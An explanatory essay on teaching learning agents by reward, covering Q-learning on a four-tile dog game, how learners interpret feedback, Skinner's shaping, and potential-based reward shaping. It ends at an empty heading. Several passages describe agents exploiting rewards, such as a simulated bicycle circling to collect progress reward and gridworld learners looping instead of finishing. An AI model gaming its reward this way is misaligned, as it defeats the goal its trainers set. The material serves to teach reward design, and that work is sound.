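# Teaching a learning agent by reward: what theory prescribes and what people do

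## Teaching by reward: the setting and the basic concepts

Teaching by reward means changing what a learner does by rewarding and punishing its actions. Parents teach children this way, and trainers teach dogs. People also teach computer programs this way, using a number that the program receives after it acts as the reward. These rewards and punishments are called evaluative feedback because they indicate how good or bad an action was, and the learner must work out what it should have done. The theory comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from numerical rewards. The evidence about human teachers comes mostly from psychology experiments.

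### A dog, four tiles and a door

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had several hundred people train simulated dogs in an online game set in a garden. Four tiles lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, with a door to the right of tile 4. The dog starts on one of the tiles and moves left or right at each step. If it goes left from tile 1 it stays there, and if it goes right from tile 4 it passes through the door and starts again on tile 4. After every step the trainer either sets a slider between −1, the harshest punishment, and +1, the largest reward, or does nothing, which counts as 0. The trainer wants the dog to head for the door from every tile.

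The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the tile the dog is on. The *actions* are left and right. A *policy* is a rule that gives the learner's action in each state. For example, "left on tiles 1 and 2, right on tiles 3 and 4" is one of the sixteen policies possible with two actions on each of four tiles. The *target policy* is the one the trainer wants the dog to learn, which is to go right on every tile. The *reward* is the number from the slider, and all of it comes from the trainer because the garden itself provides none.

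Suppose the trainer gives +1 for the step through the door and 0 for every other step, and suppose the count stops at the door. The *return* from a tile is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones weighing less:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied once for each step it is delayed. A dog that walks right from tile 2 gets rewards of 0, 0 and then 1, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The return from tile 2 is then zero, so under this trainer's scheme the dog has no reason to prefer either direction until it reaches tile 4.

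The *state value* is the return a learner can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. The *action value*, written Q, is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and follows the policy after that. For a dog with the target policy and γ = 0.9, the numbers come out like this:

| Tile | Going right (also the state value) | Going left | Advantage of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
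| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the state value, or how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in that state. Going right always has an advantage of zero for this dog, since it goes right anyway. For a dog that tosses a coin on tile 3 and goes right everywhere else, tile 3 is worth about 0.76 and a step right from it is worth 0.90, so the step has an advantage of about +0.14. A trainer who praises improvement would therefore praise the coin-tossing dog for that step, but not the dog that already goes right every time.

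### How the dog updates its numbers

A dog at the start of training knows none of these values and has to estimate them from the rewards it gets. Q-learning, a method that Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, credit to Chris Watkins in 1989, does this with a table that holds one number for each pair of state and action. The dog's table has eight entries, all zero at first. After each step the method changes only the entry for the action the dog has just taken:

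new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here, s is the tile the dog was on, a is what it did, r is the reward and s′ is the tile it landed on. The last term, max Q(s′, a′), is the larger of the two entries for that new tile. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much the new evidence replaces the old estimate.

Say the dog steps right from tile 3 to tile 4. Its entry for that step stands at 0.2, the larger entry for tile 4 is 0.6, and the trainer gives +0.5. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9:

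new Q = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.1 + 0.52 = 0.62

In *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, a thesis on how people use rewards and punishments to teach, Ho writes the rule as the old estimate plus α times an error, which is the same arithmetic. The new evidence is 1.04 and the old estimate is 0.2, so the error is 0.84. Adding half of that error to the old estimate gives 0.62.

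More than half of the new evidence in this sum came from tile 4's entry rather than from the trainer, so a punishment may not change what the dog does. Suppose the trainer instead punishes the step with −0.5. The new entry is 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.5 + 0.54) = 0.12. If the entry for going left from tile 3 is still zero, the dog will go right again next time. A dog with γ = 0 would end up at 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 and turn left. The same punishment therefore changes one dog's behaviour but not the other's, and a trainer who can see only the dogs' steps can't directly tell which dog is which.

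### Why the dog must sometimes act at random

A dog that gets a reward for stepping left learns nothing about what it would have got for stepping right. Sutton and Barto contrast this with instruction, in which the teacher names the correct action whatever the learner did. A learner that gets only rewards must therefore sometimes try actions that look worse. The simplest way to do this is the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, under which the learner usually takes the action with the highest entry but, with a small probability ε, picks among all its actions at random. In the dog game ε was 0.1 and a random pick was left half the time, so a dog that preferred right still went left about one step in twenty. On random steps a squirrel appeared on the side the dog was about to move to, so that trainers would see the move as a chase and not as something the dog had learned.

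Sutton and Barto measured the effect of occasional random choices on 2,000 artificial problems with ten actions each. A learner that never explored found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries of that action had gone badly and it never went back. A learner with ε = 0.1, which chose at random 10% of the time, usually found the best action but could choose it at most 91% of the time. That is 90% from deliberate choices and 1% from the one in ten random choices that happened to land on it.

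Exploration matters to the trainer as well, because the trainer can only give feedback on something the dog does. The dog in the game starts on tile 4, one step from the door. If it immediately learns to go right from there, it will rarely visit tiles 1 to 3, and the trainer will have little chance to teach it what to do on them. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, see this as the main reason why teaching by reward is harder than teaching by demonstration. Someone demonstrating a task passes through the important states while doing it, whereas a trainer who can only give rewards must first use them to steer the learner to each state.

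### From shaping animals to rating answers

Animal trainers faced the steering problem long before computer scientists did. In *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 *Scientific American* article, the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained how to get a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. If the dog just sits there, the trainer rewards any movement at all. Once it is moving about, the trainer rewards only a turn towards the cupboard, then only a step nearer, then only a movement that brings its nose close to the handle, until the dog touches it. In this method, called shaping by successive approximation, the trainer rewards whatever the animal already does that is closest to the target, and keeps raising the standard. Skinner thought that even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes. He added that if the trainer raises the standard too fast, the dog goes unrewarded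 for too long and loses what it had learned, and the trainer has to go back a stage.

The method also depended on timing. According to Skinner, a one-second delay ruins much of a reward's effect, and nobody can deliver food faster than that. So the trainer clicks a toy "cricket" at the moment of the movement and tosses the food afterwards. Once the dog has heard the click before food often enough, the click works as a reward by itself. Sutton and Barto trace methods like Q-learning partly to this phenomenon, in which a signal that reliably comes before a reward takes on some of the reward's effect. In the calculation above, the entry for tile 4 played the same role when it raised the value of the step that led there.

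Skinner had apparently never trained a dog this way when he wrote the article. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) describes how Skinner and two students had shaped a pigeon to bowl in 1943, and how a sceptical writer from *LOOK* magazine later brought him a Dalmatian called Agnes and asked to see her run up a wall. Skinner trained her to do it in twenty minutes, using the photographer's flash as the click and stripes on the wall to judge each higher jump. Peterson adds that Skinner was lucky with the breed, since Dalmatians jump without being trained to.

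The trainer's position stayed much the same when the learner was a software agent. In 2009 the computer scientists Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a framework in which a person shapes a software agent by rewarding it directly. Chuang and colleagues list it among the attempts to fit the learning algorithm to the way people teach. Ho also considered robots, and argued that a robot meant to learn from its owner should suit how the owner already teaches. Zhang and colleagues give a practical reason to use rewards, which is that demonstrating a task can be difficult. A trainer cannot easily show a dog how to fetch a ball in its mouth, and the user of a virtual assistant finds it easier to say whether it did a good job than to demonstrate the job.

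People who rate a chatbot's answers are also teaching by reward. The conversation so far is the state, the answer is the action, and the thumbs up or down is the reward. But raters have less information than Skinner had with Agnes, because developers generally pool the ratings of many users and train on them later. A rater therefore doesn't see the learner change and can't adjust the next rating accordingly.

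### Three questions about a reward

Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 every time the dog steps from tile 2 to tile 3. The first question is whether that is the best signal to give. The answer can be calculated if the learner, the states and the target policy are known. This problem belongs to machine teaching, the study of how to make a known learner acquire a chosen target with the least teaching effort. The second question is whether people actually give such a reward, which only an experiment can settle. The third is how the dog should interpret the +0.5, which someone has to decide if the dog is a program rather than a real animal.

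These questions need separate answers. The calculation may show that the +0.5 is a mistake because the dog can walk back and collect it again (a positive reward cycle, if the whole loop leaves it with a gain), but people may still give it. Even if most people do, they are not necessarily teaching badly, because the +0.5 would do no harm to a learner that took it as a remark, "right was correct there". Human feedback may be about a particular action, a goal the agent has misread, a general preference, or how much help the person wants, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a learner should not treat these signals as interchangeable. A single number on a slider does not show which of these the person meant.

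### What "optimal" can mean

In the least demanding sense, teaching succeeds if the learner acquires the target policy at all. Zhang and colleagues regard teaching as complete when the learner's policy matches the target in every state. The entries in the learner's table can be far from the true values, as long as right has a higher value than left on each tile, even slightly. The target doesn't have to be the best policy for the environment, since a trainer may want something else. Chuang and colleagues used this standard but gave up on a dog that had not learned within 40 steps.

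A stricter meaning is that the learner gets there in few steps. Every step costs the teacher 1, and the optimal teacher is the one with the lowest expected total:

teaching dimension = the smallest expected number of steps to the target, over all teaching strategies

A strategy here is a rule that picks the reward based on the dog's position, its last action and its current table. The word "expected" is needed because the number of steps depends partly on luck. A new dog has no preference on any tile, so it has a one in sixteen chance of going left four times in a row from tile 4. If it does, a trainer who punishes every step will have made left worse than right on all four tiles, and finishes teaching in four steps. Chuang and colleagues compute the teaching dimension for a single task, whereas Zhang and colleagues reserve the term for the hardest task in a whole family, so the two papers'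 figures are not interchangeable.

A dog owner cares most that the behaviour lasts after the feedback stops. In one of Ho's experiments, participants knew in advance that the dog would have to perform three times on its own at the end, and that their bonus depended on it. Q-learning does not guarantee that the behaviour will last. Suppose that on tile 4 the entry for right is 0.6 and the entry for left is 0.1, left over from when the trainer rewarded the dog for walking away from the door to see the other tiles. The trainer then stops giving feedback. Each trip through the door now earns no reward, so with α = 0.5 the entry for right drops to 0.3, then 0.15, then 0.075. After the third trip, left has the higher entry and the dog turns round. Skinner used this effect deliberately. He told his readers to stop rewarding an old trick and wait until the dog gave it up before teaching a new one.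 Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the program's policy as soon as the program has learned it, which a trainer cannot do with a dog.

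## Finding out how the learner reads a reward

A reward's effect depends on how the learner interprets the number. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of programs that people train, lists interpreting feedback correctly among the main challenges, since a program's interpretation determines how it changes its policy. Suppose the trainer in the dog game gives +0.5 for every step from tile 2 to tile 3, +1 for the step through the door, and nothing else. As before, the count stops at the door. Three dogs that get these same rewards but interpret them differently will learn three different things.

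### One reward, three learners

A *reward-maximising learner* treats feedback as a quantity to collect over time. Take a far-sighted one, with γ = 0.9, that uses Q-learning with α = 0.5 and starts from a table of zeros. The first +0.5 raises its entry for going right from tile 2 to 0.25. At some point the dog happens to step back from tile 3 to tile 2. The trainer gives nothing for this, but the entry for stepping back still rises, to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.11, because tile 2 is now worth something. With more practice the dog finds that it can shuttle between the two tiles and collect +0.5 on every second step. From tile 2, that is worth

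0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63

On tile 3, going back is therefore worth 0.9 × 2.63 = 2.37, while going on to the door is worth 0.9. Even on tile 4, next to the door, walking away is worth 2.13 and going through is worth 1. The trainer meant to encourage progress, but the dog gets more reward by not going through the door. With these two rewards, this happens at any γ above about 0.71.

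A short-sighted reward-maximising learner, with γ = 0, doesn't fall into this trap. Stepping back from tile 3 earns nothing immediately, so the dog has no reason to do it, but it has no reason to go right either. It has learned what to do on tiles 2 and 4, where it got rewards, but still chooses at random on tiles 1 and 3. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, explain that a trainer can use rewards to teach such a learner what to do in each state but can't convey the goal, and so has to micromanage it. A far-sighted learner needs only rewards that define the goal, for example 0 for reaching it and −1 for every other step. It can find another way if something blocks the usual path, or a better path than the trainer knew.

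The discount factor applies per step, so a learner with a high γ can still be short-sighted if its steps are short. Knox and Stone mention a program with γ = 0.99 that took a step every 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value.

An *action-signalling learner* treats feedback as evidence about which action the teacher considers correct. It concludes from the +0.5 that moving right is probably correct on tile 2. It has no reason to go back for another +0.5, because it isn't trying to accumulate reward.

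### How an action-signalling learner draws its conclusion

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give this learner a precise form. It considers every policy that the trainer might have in mind, assigns each one a probability, and revises the probabilities with Bayes' rule as feedback comes in:

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

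Here π* is a candidate for the target policy, and P(π*) is its probability before any feedback. Each further factor is the probability that the trainer would have given feedback f for action a in state s if π* were the target. The sign ∝ means the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To choose an action, the learner adds up the probabilities of all policies that prescribe left on its current tile, does the same for right, and takes the action with the larger total.

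The dog game has sixteen candidate policies. If the dog starts with no opinion, each has a probability of 1/16, and since eight of them prescribe right on tile 2, right has a probability of 0.5 there. Suppose the dog assumes that the trainer is right 80% of the time. It then expects a reward with probability 0.8 if the step was correct, and with probability 0.2, by mistake, if it wasn't. After one reward for going right from tile 2:

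P(right is correct on tile 2) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The probability of each of the eight policies that prescribe right on tile 2 has risen from 0.0625 to 0.1, and the probability of each of the others has fallen to 0.025. A second reward for the same step would raise the eight policies' total probability from 0.8 to 0.94, while a punishment would return it to 0.5. The probabilities for the other three tiles haven't changed.

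In this sum, a reward of +1 counts no more than one of +0.5. In the version that Ho and colleagues programmed, stronger feedback changes the probability more. At the setting they plot, +0.5 would raise it from 0.5 to 0.73, and +1 would raise it to 0.88. Feedback of 0 is equally likely after a correct and an incorrect action, so silence leaves the probability unchanged, but silence can lower a Q-learning dog's entries.

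No scheme is therefore best for all three dogs. If the trainer rewards only the step through the door, the far-sighted dog learns to go right on every tile, but the other two learn only what to do on tile 4. If the trainer also gives +0.5 for each of the other steps to the right, those two learn the whole route, but the far-sighted dog turns back at tile 4 because turning back is worth 2.37 and the door only 1. The trainer could get all three to the door by also punishing each step to the left with −0.5, since going back and forth would then gain nothing. But this requires feedback on every step, and the far-sighted dog needs only the reward at the door.

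### The case for treating rewards as information

The designer of a program can choose which kind of learner to build. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), ordinary reward-maximising methods are suitable only when the feedback stays the same over time and the trainer intends the learner to maximise it. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) go further and argue that a learner with a teacher should generally treat rewards and punishments as information.

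Their argument starts with an animal that has no teacher. It is born liking honey and disliking bee stings, and it learns from experience which paths lead to each. The honey is a reward, and a path's value is the reward the animal learns to expect from it. If the honey moves, the animal should change its values but not its tastes. It can judge its tastes only by what it already finds rewarding, so if it changed them, it might end up liking something harmful.

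A teacher may already know the way to the honey, so the learner can copy the teacher's values and skip the search. The teacher may also have better tastes, such as a liking for avocados, which the learner doesn't yet enjoy. Ho and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways a learner can interpret feedback and two things it can change. It can treat praise as something to collect (*reward feedback*) or as information about how good an action is (*value feedback*). It can change what it expects from an action (a *value update*) or what it likes (a *reward update*).

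They illustrate this with a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she takes the praise as a reward and updates her values, she shares to get praise. If she takes it as information about value, she concludes that sharing leads to something good, such as lasting friendships, even though she hasn't seen this yet. If she updates her rewards, she comes to enjoy sharing for its own sake. An action-signalling learner resembles the daughter who takes praise as information, but it infers only which action is correct, not how much good will come of it.

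The case against reward feedback is that it makes the teacher work indirectly. Suppose a hive is usually empty but sometimes full of bees. A parent can scold a child mildly for each visit, so that the child's average experience of the hive becomes suitably bad before the child encounters any bees. This works, but the parent has to decide how harsh each scolding should be and be there to deliver it. In a longer task, the teacher also has to punish every way of going back and earning the same praise twice. A child who understood the scolding as "that is a bad place to go" might need only one.

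### Does the lesson last, and does it spread?

Ho and colleagues claim two advantages for learners that adopt a teacher's values or rewards. One is that the behaviour persists after the teacher has gone. A daughter who shares for praise will stop when the praise stops, but one who took the praise as information will carry on, because she learns nothing new from her father's silence. They concede that the value she places on sharing will eventually fade if she never finds anything good in it. Only a reward update removes this dependence on later results.

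The most direct evidence comes from children. In a 2011 experiment by Cooke and colleagues that the paper cites, children got stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they had disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered it. The rewarded children may have adopted a new taste, or they may have eaten the vegetable for the stickers and discovered that it wasn't so bad. The second explanation doesn't require them to interpret the stickers in any special way. The paper also cites home studies in which four- and five-year-olds kept to their mothers' rules when alone, especially if the mothers' feedback had been mild and sparse. But those mothers may have scolded less because their children already took to rules easily.

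Research on motivation comes closer to testing the claim. In 1999 Deci, Koestner and Ryan reviewed many experiments in which rewards for an activity reduced people's own interest in it. Ho and colleagues summarise this work as showing that positive feedback lowered people's interest when they saw it as an attempt to control them, and raised it when they saw it as information about their competence. The effect therefore depended on how people interpreted the feedback, as the 2017 argument requires.

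The other claimed advantage is that the learner can infer more than the teacher has told it. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing on a chair. From it he could reach the counter, where there is a shiny object that she knows is a knife. If he takes the scolding as information about value, he can conclude that the counter and the shiny object are bad too, because climbing on the chair only made sense as a way of getting to them. On this account, a reward-maximising child could also learn to avoid things associated with chairs, but nothing would then stop him from avoiding the refrigerator as well.

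The dog game shows that such an inference has to come from the learner's assumptions about what trainers want. When all sixteen policies were equally likely, the reward on tile 2 taught the action-signalling dog nothing about tile 3. If the dog instead assumes from the start that the trainer wants it either to go right everywhere or to go left everywhere, the same reward raises the probability of right from 0.5 to 0.8 on all four tiles. A dog with a wrong assumption would apply the lesson to the wrong tiles. Far-sighted reward-maximising learners also have some of this ability, since they eventually learn from a single reward at the door what to do on every tile.

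The evidence for this second advantage is also weaker, and comes mainly from studies of imitation. In one, Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something, and the children did what the adult had been trying to do. Ho and colleagues say that these mental abilities have rarely been tested with rewards and punishments, and they call their evidence circumstantial.

### What the learner needs to know about the teacher

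A learner that takes rewards as messages must first recognise which rewards are messages. Classmates who laugh at a boy for passing gas have rewarded him, in a sense, but they aren't teaching him anything. Studies of demonstration suggest that children use cues such as eye contact and hearing their name to tell when an adult means to teach. The learner must then work out what the message means. If a dog is rewarded for stepping right onto tile 3, the reward could mean that moving right was correct, that tile 3 is a good place to be, or that the dog is getting closer to the goal.

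*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out a general method for a robot to infer what a person wants. The robot assumes that the person chose their feedback, out of everything they could have given, because it roughly served their goal, and it infers the goal from that choice. It often can't observe the alternatives, and if it guesses them wrongly, it may infer the wrong goal.

The learner must also be able to trust the teacher. The action-signalling dog reached 0.8 because it assumed a trainer who is right 80% of the time. If the trainer had been pressing buttons at random, the correct answer would have been 0.5. A competent teacher may also be self-interested, and Ho and colleagues note that people use rewards and punishments to benefit themselves as well as the learner. They suggest that a learner should adopt tastes only from people who have earned some confidence, such as its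 parents or visibly healthy adults. The persistence that makes this kind of learning attractive is a drawback when the lesson was wrong. A child who has a bad habit only because it earns praise will drop it when the praise stops, but a child who has come to like the habit will keep it.

If these demands are real, animals that are poor at reading minds should seldom teach by reward and punishment, and Ho and colleagues find roughly this in the literature. Female macaques pucker their lips at their infants, apparently to encourage them to walk, but in twelve weeks of observation, the encouraged infants walked significantly more than the others in only one week. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such teaching may be hard to detect in the wild.

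People seem to read punishments as messages. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. Pet dogs are good at maximising rewards, but Ho and colleagues cite studies in which dogs, unlike wolves, responded to human signals such as eye contact. It is still an open question whether a dog treats a biscuit as a reward to maximise or as feedback on its behaviour, and the answer may vary with the situation.

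### What to do for each learner

| Learner | What to reward | What to avoid | Once it has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted reward-maximising | Reaching the door | Paying for a step that the dog can undo and repeat at a profit | Keep rewarding the door, or put something the dog likes behind it |
| Short-sighted reward-maximising (γ = 0) | The correct step on every tile, at once | Rewarding only the door | Keep rewarding the steps |
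| Action-signalling | The correct step on every tile; punish wrong steps | Rewarding steps that are only roughly right | Stop; silence leaves its conclusions alone |

The warning about rewarding roughly right steps applies to Skinner's shaping, which starts by rewarding crude movements. An action-signalling learner would count those early rewards as evidence that the crude movements were the correct ones, and the trainer would have to outweigh that evidence later.

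### Two checks on an unknown learner

The trainer of a program can ask its developer what the discount factor is and how the program uses feedback. With an animal, or a program whose workings are secret, the trainer has to work these out from its behaviour. Ho and colleagues point out that reward-maximising and action-signalling learners behave identically in a task with a single action, such as pressing a lever once, so the trainer needs a task with several steps that the learner can reverse.

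One check is whether the learner undoes a rewarded step to repeat it. The trainer gives +0.5 for every step to the right and +1 at the door, and does nothing when the dog goes left. A far-sighted reward-maximising dog will eventually start turning back at tile 4, while the other two will walk through the door. A single turn is weak evidence, because the game's random steps make any dog turn back there about one time in twenty. Turns on two successive visits would happen by accident only about once in 400 pairs of visits.

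The learner may also go back by a roundabout route to collect the same rewards again. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues imagine a dog, Fido, whose owner praises him on the path to the house and scolds him in the garden. Fido reaches the door, doubles back through the garden and walks up the path again. If each loop brings two scoldings at −0.5 and four praises at +0.5, he gains one point per loop, before discounting.

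A dog that never turns back could still be far-sighted. It may not have discovered the loop yet, or something else may earn it more reward. If the dog also counts the rewards that come after the door, then going through repeatedly for +1 each time earns more than turning back, and it will look just like the other two. The check also fails if the trainer scolds every step back, because the loop then brings no net reward.

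The check can't distinguish a short-sighted reward-maximising dog from an action-signalling one, because with γ = 0 an action's value is just the feedback it gets. To tell them apart, the trainer can stop the feedback and see whether the behaviour lasts. The dog needs another rewarded action to switch to, so the trainer first rewards it a little for going left from tile 4 and then more for going right. A Q-learning dog with this history will turn round after a few unrewarded trips through the door, as in the earlier example. An action-signalling dog that got one reward for left and three for right goes right with probability 0.94, and will still do so after a hundred trips without feedback.

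Without the rival habit, the result can mislead. Suppose a short-sighted dog's entries are +0.25 for right and −0.25 for left. When the trainer goes silent, both shrink towards zero but never cross, so a dog that always takes the higher entry keeps going right, and the trainer may wrongly conclude that it took the rewards as information. A real dog may also keep going through the door because it likes what is in the house. The trainer can also make the opposite mistake. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, observe that if a trainer mostly gives treats and rarely punishes, the absence of a treat suggests that the action was wrong. A learner that reasons this way may abandon the behaviour when the treats stop, even though it took them as information.

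## Setting rewards that the learner cannot exploit

A far-sighted reward-maximising learner takes whichever path earns it the most reward, even one the trainer never thought of. A corridor with three tiles and a goal is small enough to check every path by hand. A dog starts on tile 1 and can step forward or back, though a step back from tile 1 leaves it where it is. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward, including the one from tile 3 into the goal, and 0 for each step back. Rewards stop once the dog reaches the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

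Walking straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² = 2.71

Pacing between tiles 1 and 2 earns +1 on every second step:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The dog can do slightly better by walking to tile 3 and then pacing between tiles 3 and 2, which earns 5.74. On tile 3 the goal is one step away, but entering it is worth 1 and turning back is worth 4.74, so a dog that has learned these values never enters it. The pacing is a positive reward cycle because each lap earns a net gain. In this corridor, turning back is worth more than entering the goal at any γ above about 0.62.

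### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of a learner exploiting its reward comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

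A large prize at the goal may not help. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step, gains 3 for each step in the right direction and gains 100 for arriving. Each trip forward and back gives a net reward of 1, so if later rewards count in full, enough trips are worth more than any prize. With discounting, a large enough prize works. In the corridor, the reward for the step into the goal would have to be more than 4.74 at γ = 0.9, and almost 50 at γ = 0.99.

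Newer learning algorithms can also exploit a bonus for progress instead of learning the task. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) describes a program that had to cross a small grid to a goal through the only gap in a wall or a line of lava. When it got a bonus for each move closer to the goal and nothing for moves away, it did not learn the task in any of 20 runs of three million steps each. In almost every final test, it went round in loops. Without any bonus, the same program reached the goal in almost every final test on the grid with the wall.

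### Rewarding only the goal, or punishing steps back

The safest repair is to reward only the step into the goal. Pacing then earns nothing, and walking straight from tile 1 earns 0.81. But a new dog has no reason to prefer either direction until it first reaches the goal. If it moves at random, that takes 12 steps on average in this corridor and 930 in a corridor of 30 tiles. The first arrival changes only the table entry for tile 3, and the dog has to walk the corridor again before the entries for tiles further back change.

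The trainer can instead keep the +1 for each step forward and punish each step back. Let p be the size of the punishment. If the dog steps back from tile 3 and then walks straight to the goal, it gets −p and then, one step later, the 1.9 that tile 2 is worth:

−p + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 − p

The goal is worth 1, so the punishment p must be more than 0.71. On tile 2, 0.54 would be enough. With p = 0.8, each lap still gives a small net reward, but pacing from tile 1 earns only 1.47 in total, less than the 2.71 for walking straight.

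The punishment needed depends on γ and rises to 0.97 at γ = 0.99. A trainer who doesn't know γ can use −1, which is enough in this corridor for any γ. The corridor has only one way back, but in an open garden the dog can return by many routes, some made up mostly of sideways steps. The trainer then has to set the rewards and punishments so that none of these routes gives the dog a net gain.

### Scoring places instead of moves

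Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this problem by having the trainer score places rather than moves. Each state gets a score Φ (phi), called its potential, and the trainer calculates the reward for a move from the scores at its two ends:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the learner leaves and s′ is the one it reaches. The trainer adds F to the task's existing reward. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition never changes which policies are best. This method is called potential-based shaping. It differs from Skinner's shaping, in which the trainer keeps raising the standard.

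Suppose that the task's own reward is +1 for reaching the goal, and that each tile's score is minus its distance to the goal. The scores are −3, −2 and −1 for the tiles and 0 for the goal. The step from tile 1 to tile 2 earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and the next two steps forward earn 1.1 and 1.0. A step back costs 0.7 from tile 2 and 0.8 from tile 3. From shaping alone, the two ways of behaving now earn the same:

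- Walking straight: 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 3.00
- Pacing between tiles 1 and 2: (1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.81) = 3.00

Even a dog that keeps bumping into the wall behind tile 1 earns 0.3 each time, which also adds up to 3.00. The goal's own reward therefore determines which behavior has the highest return, adding 0.81 for walking straight and nothing for the others.

The proof takes a few lines. Follow the learner along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

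[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens at every later state, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the path ends at the goal, the first term is zero because the goal's score is zero. If the path goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the scores stay within fixed limits. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀) on every path, which is 3.00 for a dog that starts on tile 1. Shaping adds this same amount to the return of every policy, so it does not change how they rank.

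In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that a loop can earn shaping reward, though people sometimes take the theorem to rule this out. A lap from tile 1 to tile 2 and back earns 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57. But it also delays the remaining 3.00 by two steps, which reduces its value by 0.19 × 3.00 = 0.57, so the dog gains nothing by looping.

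### Which other rewards are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the rewards for moves don't have this form, the trainer needs to know more about the environment to be sure they won't make a wrong policy the best one. (Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is always harmless.) Other schemes can still work in particular environments. In the corridor, punishing steps back by 0.8 works although it doesn't fit the formula, and so does the original +1 for each step forward if the dog's γ is 0.5. But both depend on facts about this corridor and this dog, whereas potential-based shaping works in any environment.

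If the trainer does know the environment, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition. The trainer must be able to assign each state a number Ψ (psi) so that

reward + γΨ(next state) = Ψ(current state)

holds for every correct move, while the left side is smaller for every wrong move. With +1 for each step forward, the correct moves fix the numbers at 2.71, 1.9 and 1 for the three tiles and 0 for the goal. If a step back from tile 3 costs 0.8, the left side is −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 0.91. That is below 1, so the scheme passes on this tile, and it passes on the other two as well. With a punishment of 0.6, the left side is 1.11 and the scheme fails.

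Rewarding the dog only once for each tile also stops the pacing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards that language models write, warns that such one-time bonuses can still change which path is best. For example, a bonus for visiting a tile off the direct route may send the dog on a detour. Bonuses that the learner can collect at every step are worse, because they can make it worthwhile to put off finishing.

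In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting whatever rewards a trainer chooses into the safe form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best policy. The 2025 paper's method instead corrects each bonus during training. According to Bahrpeyma, it uses the learner's estimates to check how good an action is for the task, then lowers any bonus that would make a worse action attractive and raises any that would put a best action at a disadvantage. The method works only if the learner eventually settles on stable behaviour. It also needs access to the learner's estimates, so it can be used to train programs but not animals such as dogs.

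### Shaping as a head start

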